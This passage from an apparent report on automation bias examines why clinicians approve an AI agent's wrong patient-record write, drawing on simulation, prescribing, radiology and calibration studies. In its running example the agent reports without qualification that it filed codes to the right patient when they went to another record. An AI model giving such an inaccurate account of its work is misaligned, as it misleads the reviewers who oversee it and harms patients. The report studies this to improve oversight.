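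In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid after completing a long training session. The researchers explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row, then wrong about the next. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. The fault wasn't unusually difficult, since 13 of the 14 students in a comparison group without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

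Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to refute it. The other 7 had skipped readings they needed.

Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. This suggests that the students who missed it didn't notice the contradiction, because someone who had noticed it and was deciding what to believe would presumably have slowed down too. The two groups had spent the same time per reading during the earlier faults, so their usual pace didn't distinguish the students who would later miss the error.

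Manzey and colleagues didn't consider the timing conclusive, so they designed a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then used a questionnaire to ask which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the important readings related to each other. By comparing the answers with the log, they could separate students who hadn't taken in the contradiction from those who knew about it and followed the aid anyway.

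| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not report them correctly | 11 (together with the row below) | 4 |
| Had opened them all, could report them, and accepted anyway | | 1 |

Three of the four students who couldn't report the readings correctly said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal. It had been much too low, but the aid's wrong diagnosis would have predicted a normal flow. It seems they saw what they expected to see. The one student who knew about the contradiction couldn't clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis.

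However, the questionnaire tests memory, which can change to fit a decision. A student might have noticed the low flow, dismissed it, and a minute later remembered it as normal. All but 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall every reading they had checked, so the questions weren't too hard. But people who have just caught an error have a good reason to remember how they did it. The experiment shows that all three causes occur, but with only 11 errors to divide among them, it gives only a rough idea of how common each one is.

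The shares would probably be different for an approval screen. In the first experiment, students with an aid took between 20 and 30 seconds on average to identify a fault, while the physician in the Keller case has a few seconds for the whole approval. With less time, more people would probably never look. But people who do look can easily mistake two seven-digit numbers that differ in one place for each other, especially after reading that the codes went to Maria Keller's record.

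If a hospital's quality department had checked the logs to see whether the 11 students in the first experiment opened the patient's record before approving, it would have found nothing wrong.

### How checking wears off

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* builds on a theory that Manzey and Raja Parasuraman published two years earlier in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. According to this theory, people who fail to monitor a system and people who accept its wrong advice are mostly doing the same thing, shifting their attention from the system to other tasks that need it more. How much attention they shift depends on the person, the situation and the system.

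Experience with the system changes how carefully people check it. Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops. In the first, a person checks the system's output and finds it correct, so they trust it more and check the next output a little less thoroughly. If nothing bad happens, they learn that less checking is enough and check even less the next time. In the second, the person catches an error, trusts the system less, and checks more carefully.

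Their second experiment tested both loops. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In each half, some students then worked through 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the rest through 20.

Of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, students' trust fell sharply after the failure and slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking at a high rate throughout. These students opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, while students with no early failure opened 92.0%. Bahner and colleagues had already found a similar benefit from experiencing failures.

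The evidence that success makes people careless is weaker. Trust rose as correct diagnoses accumulated, but students were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. Among those with no early failure, 6 of 22 accepted it after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Students also didn't check the necessary readings significantly less over the session. In the first experiment, they checked less over time, but they dropped only readings that were useful but not essential.

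One possible explanation is that the aid had been right throughout training, so much of the decline in checking may have happened before the researchers began to measure it. Another is that a few hours are too short, since Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects take months or years to develop in real workplaces. There is good experimental support for the claim that people check more after they notice a failure, but for now it is a plausible hypothesis that each uneventful approval reduces later checking.

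The second claim is less reassuring for patient records than it sounds, because reviewers learn only from the failures they notice. In the simulated capsule, a student who ordered the wrong repair found out at once because the warning light stayed red. In the Keller case, the storage tool returns a success message, the item leaves the queue, and the physician may never find out about the error.

Catches also become rarer as checking declines. Suppose that an agent picks the wrong record in one write out of 500, and that a reviewer who compares the numbers always spots the error. A reviewer who compares them on half of all approvals catches an error about once in 1,000 approvals. If the same reviewer slips to comparing them on one approval in ten, the next catch comes after about 5,000, and in the meantime every approval seems to confirm that checking is unnecessary. (The numbers are invented,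 but the relationship holds for any error rate.)

### Whether "complacency" is the right word

Researchers sometimes label a whole class of errors as complacency. For example, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that such labels often misdescribe what people are doing. Calling an error complacency suggests that the person at the screen is at fault, which leads managers to respond by training staff and urging them to be more careful when the cause may lie elsewhere.

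Alberdi and colleagues' main example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. If the software rarely misses a cancer, the absence of a mark is evidence that there is no cancer, and a radiologist who searches unmarked areas less thoroughly is drawing a correct inference. They call this "normative reliance", meaning reliance that a rational decision-maker would also show. The radiologist will still miss some of the cancers that the software misses.

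A radiologist may also start to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient whose mammogram has no marks. That is reasonable too, because a screening program can handle only a limited number of recalls and the marks already lead to some extra ones. In other cases, the software harms performance even when nobody relies on it. False marks take time to dismiss, and a correct mark among several obviously false ones may look equally worthless. In their own study of such software, Alberdi and colleagues found errors of this general kind even among users who said they distrusted it.

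The same reasoning applies to an agent that is supposed to flag identity conflicts. Let *p* be the share of visits with a conflict, *s* the share of those that the agent flags, and *f* the share of sound visits that it flags by mistake. If the agent flags nothing on a visit, the probability that the visit has a conflict is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose that one visit in 200 has a conflict, and that the agent flags 90% of visits with a conflict and 5% of those without one. About one in 1,900 unflagged visits then has a conflict, so a busy physician has some reason to focus on other things. But if the agent never flags anything, as GPT-4.1 never flagged a wrong digit, one in 200 unflagged visits still has a conflict, and the absence of a flag is no evidence that the record is right.

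So the same behavior can be sensible with one agent and dangerous with another, and the physician usually can't tell which kind of agent they are using. The hospital can find out by measuring *s*. If it hasn't, calling the physician complacent blames the wrong party.

Checking also takes the reviewer's time, while the benefit goes to people the reviewer may never meet. If one write in 1,000 goes to the wrong record and comparing the numbers takes five seconds, a reviewer spends about 83 minutes on comparisons for each error caught. That is a small burden compared with repairing two patients' records, let alone treating someone for a disease he doesn't have. But the reviewer usually has other patients waiting, so skipping the comparison can be a reasonable response to the workload even though it is bad for the hospital.

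Alberdi and colleagues discuss only omission errors with alerting tools, so the objection applies only by analogy to a physician who approves an agent's false statement. It also fits some of the students in the capsule experiments better than others. Skipping readings that were useful but unnecessary was efficient, but skipping the necessary ones was not, because the researchers had told everyone to check and warned that the aid could be wrong. The students who opened the readings without taking them in hadn't decided to save effort, since they did the work of checking without benefiting from it.

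Judging complacency against a system's reliability avoids part of the problem, because calling a reviewer complacent then requires a standard for how much checking the system needs and a record of how much the reviewer did.

### What would have helped in the Keller case

The physician who never looked at the earlier visits needs the contradicting number to be harder to overlook and easier to check. Both numbers should be next to each other and close to the approve button, without a click or a scroll in between. Even people who are trying to check properly do it less often when it takes more effort. In the first capsule experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a diagnosis was simple to verify and 91.1% when verifying it also required them to intervene in the system. The drop was largest among students whose aid carried out repairs for them. If a reviewer has to open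 a second record to verify a patient's identity, that is probably the first step they will skip. A reminder is a poor substitute for an easier check, since adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference in another of Skitka's studies.

Placing the numbers side by side may not be enough for a physician who looked at both and took them to be the same. The screen could make the difference more obvious by highlighting the digit that differs or, better, by showing the name and date of birth on the record that the number opens. Daniel Osei, born in 1989, is much harder to mistake for Maria Keller than 4071856 is for 4071836. The screen could also ask the physician to select the patient whose record is about to change, a task they can't complete without processing the difference. This could work provided that the options come from the registration system and not from the agent's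 own message.

The physician who assumed that Keller had a duplicate record had already noticed the difference, so highlighting it would add nothing. The physician needed a way to test the assumption. Osei's name and date of birth would have refuted it at once, so the record owner's identity is perhaps the most useful thing to display. It helps with both misreading and discounting. In a less obvious case, such as two records with the same name and slightly different dates of birth, the physician may be unable to tell whether both belong to the same patient. The screen should then offer an alternative to approval, such as a button that holds the write and sends the question to the registration staff. Skitka's reactor and car scenarios suggest that people are more willing to follow a warning when it comes with an action they can take, although those studies did not involve reviewing patient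 records.

These measures can interfere with each other. Alberdi and colleagues warn that blocking one cause of error may leave the main cause untouched or make another worse. Requiring the physician to select a patient for every approval makes it harder to approve without taking in the name, but it also slows the queue, and a physician who falls behind will look less carefully at everything else on the screen.

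Any redesign should therefore start with finding out which cause is most common, and the questionnaire from the second capsule experiment can help. When a reviewer approves a planted conflict, the tester can pause the test and ask which record number was in the header, which number the earlier visits had, and whether they matched. A reviewer who says the numbers matched either didn't look at them or didn't take them in, and eye tracking or a screen that reveals each number only on a click could show which. If the reviewer answers correctly, the tester can ask why they approved anyway.

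## Gauge how far clinicians follow wrong advice

The flight and capsule simulations tested students with no medical training. Researchers have run similar experiments with clinicians and medical students. The best-known results range from 7% to a fall of about 60 percentage points, partly because the researchers counted different things.

### Four figures from one set of readings

Suppose a physician reads 100 ECGs for atrial fibrillation without help and gets 80 right. Some weeks later, she reads the same ECGs with software that suggests an answer for each. The software is wrong on 20 of them. She got 16 of those 20 right on her own, but she now changes 4 of those 16 to the software's wrong answer.

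One measure of automation bias is the share of initially correct judgements that wrong advice overturns, here 4 of 16, or 25%. Another compares accuracy with wrong advice and accuracy without advice on the same cases. Hers falls from 16 of 20 (80%) to 12 of 20 (60%), a loss of 20 points. If *a* is her accuracy alone, *o* is the share of correct judgements overturned, and *r* is the share of her own mistakes that she corrects despite the wrong advice, then

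accuracy with wrong advice = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

In this example *r* is zero, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. With yes-or-no questions *r* is usually small, because wrong advice matches the mistake the person has already made.

Studies also report two other figures that look similar. Suppose that on the 80 ECGs where the software is right, its advice leads her to correct 8 of her 16 mistakes, raising her accuracy on those ECGs from 80% to 90%.

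| What the figure compares | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Correct judgements overturned, out of those that met wrong advice | 4 of 16, or 25% |
| Accuracy without advice and with wrong advice, same cases | 80% to 60%, a fall of 20 points |
| Accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice | 90% to 60%, a fall of 30 points |
| Correct judgements overturned, out of all readings | 4 of 100, or 4% |

Every row is based on the same four mistakes. The third row looks worse than the second because it adds the help from good advice to the harm from bad advice. The last row depends heavily on how often the software is wrong, so a low figure there may only mean that the software was rarely wrong.

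### What the reviews and the prescribing experiment found

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. It proposed counting "negative consultations", cases in which a person dropped a right answer for the software's wrong one. The rates in the review ranged from 6% to 11%.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias occurs in single tasks as well as when people handle several tasks at once, which was usually thought to be necessary. The single tasks were typically diagnostic ones in which checking the software's answer takes a lot of work. Later researchers cite this review for a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. That is a relative increase, so a clinician who errs in 20% of cases alone would err in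 about 25% with wrong advice. The estimate is also uncertain because, as Lyell and Coiera warn, few of the studies tested the bias against a control condition.

The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* did have a control. It had 120 medical students in their last two years prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios, the software correctly alerted the students to that drug. In others, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a safe one. In the rest, it gave no alerts.

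| Alerts in the scenario | Prescribed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The paper reports 28.7% more omission errors and 56.9% more commission errors with wrong alerts, but its table shows that both figures are percentage-point differences. The students' total errors, including typing mistakes, rose by 86.6%, from 320 without alerts to 597 with wrong ones.

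Automation bias doesn't account for all of the 77.8%, because the students missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs in the control condition, when they had no software to rely on. The false alerts are stronger evidence of automation bias, because hardly anyone left out the safe drug without one. The students also knew that the alerts could be wrong, and had instructions to check every alert in a built-in drug reference and follow the reference if the two disagreed.

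*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) examined how well students checked alerts against a reference. In scenarios where they opened the reference, students spent 34% of their time in it when there was no alert, 26.6% when the alert was wrong and 18.2% when it was correct. Those who didn't open the relevant page, which was one click away, made more errors. But of the students who opened the page that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% followed the alert anyway. The capsule experiments found the same thing among engineers.

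Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load on users, but the prescribing data offer little support for this. Neither interruptions nor longer drug lists changed how much the students relied on the alerts, and students who missed dangerous drugs had a lower load than those who caught them. Perhaps they found the task easy because they were not checking. An easy approval screen could also lead clinicians to approve an agent's actions without checking them.

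These were students in a simulation, so no patients were harmed. The ECG study cited in *Black Box Warning* involved real patients. Clinicians accepted the wrong readings in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong.

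According to Roy and colleagues' summary of the results, inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These falls belong in the third row of the ECG table because they compare right suggestions with wrong ones. They therefore include any gain from the right suggestions, and they don't show how the radiologists would have scored on the same 12 mammograms without suggestions. A BI-RADS score also has several levels, and a radiologist can choose the wrong one without overlooking a cancer.

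The AI system was simulated, and it was wrong about 30% of the time in that part of the test. A hospital would be unlikely to keep software that bad, so radiologists probably see wrong suggestions less often in practice than they did in the experiment. However, they may accept a larger share of the ones they see. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites evidence that highly accurate automation makes people more likely to follow its mistakes.

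### The newest studies

In a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had already trained in AI literacy, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies that measure clinicians working with AI. Knowing that language models make mistakes is therefore not enough to catch a particular mistake. All the physicians had the training, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies, and that the size and duration of the harm are still uncertain.

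A study of pathologists is more informative about time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second limit for half of the images. The AI was a real detection model that was accurate on about half of the images and far off on many of the others.

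An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch was a mistake in 38 cases and an improvement in 29.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7% and note that it matches the 6% to 11% in the review by Goddard and colleagues. But they divide by all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert had been wrong from the start. The share of correct judgements overturned after wrong advice must therefore be higher, perhaps much higher. However, some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway. An expert who estimates 24% one week may estimate 27% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure this variation.

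Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 in the 280 assessments under the countdown and 19 in the 280 without it. In those cases, the estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group, this difference is suggestive at best.

The experts did lean on the AI more when they were short of time. The usual way to measure this is the weight of advice,

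(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. An expert who says 20%, sees the AI say 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5 (and has crossed the 25% line). Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always stays between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Experts with more years in the field gave the AI somewhat less weight, and those who felt more confident while using it gave it more.

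With Maria Keller and Daniel Osei, though, the write goes to either the right record or the wrong one, so the frequency of errors matters but their size has no equivalent. The experiment's frequency results don't support the FDA's statement that urgency increases automation bias, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. Rosbach and colleagues point out that clinical time pressure usually comes from a large number of cases, which a ten-second countdown reproduces poorly, and that they had too few reversals to detect a modest effect.

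### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

It may be unfair to blame automation if people follow bad advice from any source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* by giving clinicians advice written entirely by humans and varying only whether they labelled it as coming from an AI or a human. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate under either label.

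The objection is at least partly right. Much of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice, which also fits Skitka's finding that students had no built-in preference for a computer over gauges. But the experiment tested only the effect of a label, and its failure to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Actual AI output may also differ from a colleague's advice in other ways, including how confident it sounds.

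Other studies give mixed evidence on whether people discount advice because it comes from AI. An early version of a scoping review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reports that people with negative views of AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a human. Roy and colleagues cite work in which people punished a machine more harshly than a human expert for the same error rate. Yet Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 that people give to advice in general, and 0.54 that general practitioners gave to AI advice on cancer risk. The two averages come from different tasks, so they are only loosely comparable.

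Equal deference would do little to reassure a hospital, because relabeling the agent's message as a clerk's wouldn't make the physician check more carefully. A fair comparison between an agent and a clerk would depend on which of them picks the wrong record more often, and on whether either detects the error. A clerk who has just spoken to Keller has a source of information that the agent lacks.

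### When good advice outweighs bad

A more serious objection is that these experiments dwell on the cases where software fails. If advice raises accuracy by *g* points when it is right and lowers it by *h* points when it is wrong, and a share *w* of it is wrong, the net effect is

(1 − *w*)*g* − *wh*,

which is positive as long as *w* is below *g*/(*g* + *h*). In the ECG example *g* is 10 and *h* is 20, so the software helps if it is wrong less than a third of the time. It was wrong 20% of the time, and the physician's overall accuracy rose from 80% to 84%.

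The same calculation applies to the prescribing experiment. Correct alerts prevented 188 errors and wrong alerts added 277, over equal numbers of scenarios, so the software would have reduced total errors as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 40% of scenarios. This overstates the benefit of the alerts, because every scenario contained a dangerous drug for them to catch. Most real prescriptions contain no such drug, but false alerts would still occur.

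Randomized trials answer the question better because their results already include the harm from wrong advice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI support in breast screening with more than 105,000 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI support and 40.4% without it.

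These benefits to patients are a reason not to ban decision support because of automation bias, but they don't extend to every task. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians seem to have made too little use of good advice. A 2026 version of the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also finds that people agree with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, so they don't simply accept whatever the AI recommends.

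An average gain can also hide losses among some readers. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. With the software, the readers who were worst at telling cancers from harmless findings caught 1.6 percentage points more cancers, while the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer. This complicates the view that software misleads experts least.

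An agent's correct statements about patient identity have almost no benefit for error detection. A correct suggestion on a mammogram can show a radiologist something she would have missed. But if the agent correctly states that it filed the codes in Keller's record, there is no identity error for the physician to detect, and a false statement can lead her to overlook one. The agent may still save hours of filing, but a hospital can keep that benefit without letting the agent vouch for the patient's identity.

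### Why an identity check is a different task

None of these experiments asked clinicians to check whose record an agent had changed, so their rates can't be used as estimates for the Keller case. Some of the differences make identity errors easier to catch. Diagnosis is uncertain, so a pathologist who moves halfway toward a second estimate may be acting rationally. But an agent's assurance can't outweigh a visible difference between two record numbers. Comparing the numbers takes seconds and needs no medical knowledge. If the bias grows with the work of checking, as Lyell and Coiera found, identity errors should be among the easier ones to resist.

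But clinical expertise doesn't help with a check that doesn't require it. Experience softened the effect of wrong suggestions in mammography and reduced reliance on AI in pathology, presumably because experts had strong opinions of their own about the images. A cardiologist with twenty years of experience has no such opinion about whether Keller's number ends in 36 or 56. A senior reviewer may therefore be no safer than a junior one, and may be more tempted to spend those seconds on the diagnosis.

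The physician also forms no initial judgement for the agent to overturn. The radiologists had to look at every mammogram to rate it, but a physician can approve a write without deciding whose record it is, unless the screen includes a step that forces that decision.

Conflicts are also far rarer than the errors in these experiments. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study were wrong, and the medical students saw wrong alerts in a third of their scenarios. A reviewer of patient records may compare numbers all day and find no conflict. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists repetitive work and time pressure among the conditions in which overreliance causes both omission and commission errors. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises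 that a case is normal. An agent's report that it has filed the codes successfully is a similar message.

An incident described in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient safety magazine PSQH, shows that people can fail a simple matching task even after noticing the mismatch. A pharmacy worker using the ordering software accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in place of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A nurse later noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet disagreed with a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but she trusted the display.

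The nurse's mistake resembles that of the physician who notices the wrong digit in Keller's number and approves anyway. One case can't show how often this happens. A hospital could measure it by giving the same planted conflicts to two groups of reviewers, one with the agent's success message on the screen and one without it. If reviewers catch 70% without the message and 50% with it, the message accounts for a 20-point drop, which removing it may reverse. Reviewers miss the other 30% even without the agent's message to defer to, and making the agent more accurate or its messages less confident wouldn't help them catch those conflicts.

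## Judge what confident wording adds

The agent in the Keller case reported, without qualification, that it had copied the codes to her record. A vendor might offer to soften such messages or put a confidence figure next to them. To judge the offer, a hospital has to separate the model's internal probability (a number that software can compute from the model's output), the confidence its words express, and the confidence a reader takes from them. For example, a model might give the code I48.91 a probability of 70%, write "The diagnosis is atrial fibrillation", and leave the physician 95% sure.

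### Calibration

A source that gives probabilities is calibrated if its claims are right as often as those probabilities imply. For example, 80% of the entries it marks as 80% certain should be correct. The table below uses invented figures for a tool that has coded 1,000 visits.

| Stated confidence | Entries | Correct entries | Accuracy | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 |
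| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 |
| 98% | 700 | 630 | 90% | 8 |

The tool is calibrated at 60% and overconfident above that. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the entries. Here it is

0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.6 points.

Besides a low calibration error, a reviewer needs the tool to have good discrimination, meaning that it gives correct entries higher figures than wrong ones. The tool got 840 of the 1,000 entries right, so if it displayed 84% next to every entry, its calibration error would be zero, but the reviewer couldn't use that figure to choose which entries to check. Discrimination is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen correct entry has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

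### What readers take from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures to compare models with their readers. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of the models' internal probabilities, so the models answered only about 50% to 63% correctly.

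The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

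The second experiment varied the wording and length of the answers. Each answer began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident, but also when the answer was longer. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones: discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. An agent that adds a paragraph about how it filed Keller's codes would probably make the physician more confident without making the approval any safer. The models in these experiments are old, but the effect of length comes from how readers respond, so it may well apply to newer models too.

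Small changes in phrasing can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it: 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every rate listed is a multiple of 4%, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements. With so few, the difference between "pretty" and "fairly" could be chance, but the difference between the extremes is far too large to be.

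### Whether hedges improve decisions

When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did no better than before when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Knowing that an answer is doubtful only helps people who have a better answer or can find one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

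*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 laypeople answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI system that was right on half of the questions. In two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
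| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with hedges like "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with hedges like "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They made people more accurate even though Kim and colleagues assigned them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably worked by leading people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the rest. Their accuracy was about the same on hedged and unhedged answers, which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general.

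The group without AI was the most accurate, and its members searched the internet for 92.9% of the questions. So the hedges mostly restored checking that the AI had displaced. This is partly encouraging for hospitals, because a physician who doubts a record number can look it up and get a much clearer answer than a web search gives on a medical question.

### Persuasive explanations and the order of presentation

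Language models usually give reasons for their conclusions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how explanations affect people's judgments. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin conditions with help from an AI system. Some saw only its diagnosis and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

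The 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was right, its advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with a written explanation and by 8.6 without one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and by 14.6 without one. The explanations therefore added 4.8 points to the benefit of good advice and 6.5 points to the harm of bad advice, so they would improve accuracy overall as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time. In patient identity checks, correct statements help the reviewer so little that persuasive wording mainly adds to the harm of false ones, so that threshold doesn't apply.

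The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But without AI, the physicians' first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for that conclusion, because the students relied on the AI more.

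The order of presentation may also matter. About half of the participants made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's suggestion. The others saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered their diagnosis with it hidden. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, reports that physicians who saw the suggestion first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it", especially when it came with a written explanation.

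The figures in the preprint are less certain. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share whom the researchers classed as deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI came first. After adjustment for experience, age and other factors, the difference was 12.1 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

The measure of deference is also rough, because it can include physicians who ignored the AI. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Each physician saw two or three cases where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get all of these cases wrong about three times in four, and could then be counted as deferential.

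Still, people may judge more independently before they see an answer. Sánchez includes this idea in what he calls calibrated reliance, in which clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting the AI, though he offers it as a framework, not a finding. For patient identity, a physician needs only a few seconds to check whose record is about to change before reading the agent's message.

Other experiments support giving experts explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate when the AI explained its predictions than when it gave only the predictions, and the improvement didn't depend on their experience. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations also increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses.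 In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08).

These explanations were about something the doctors could examine, such as the border of a mole. The statement that the codes went to Maria Keller's record doesn't point the reader to anything they could check it against. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu warns that the same explanation "can help an expert and mislead a beginner". A physician judging a claim about a record number may be more like the laypeople in this study than the dermatologists.

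### Confidence in the code and confidence in the patient

All of these experiments concern the content of an answer. An entry in a patient record also has to be in the right record. If the agent is 98% sure of the code and 80% sure of the patient, and the two are independent, the probability that the whole entry is right is

0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784,

or about 78%. If the screen shows only the 98%, the physician sees an almost certain entry that is actually wrong more than one time in five.

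The assumption of independence hardly matters here. If *c* is the probability that the code is right and *p* the probability that the patient is right, then however the two are related,

*c* + *p* − 1 ≤ probability that both are right ≤ the smaller of *c* and *p*.

With these figures, the result must lie between 78% and 80%. A perfect coding model would therefore raise it by at most 2 points, while resolving the patient's identity would raise it to 98%.

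A figure for the patient is harder to obtain, because the model's internal probability can't supply it. The agent copied the number 4071856 from the header of Keller's visit. A model would probably give each of those digits a probability close to 100%, because each digit is in the header. That probability reflects how reliably the model copies and doesn't measure whether the number belongs to Keller. Kim and colleagues similarly note that, for language models in general, the probability of generating an output may not be what users mean by certainty. A usable figure would have to come from data on how often a header with a given pattern of matching and conflicting fields turns out to belong to the patient.

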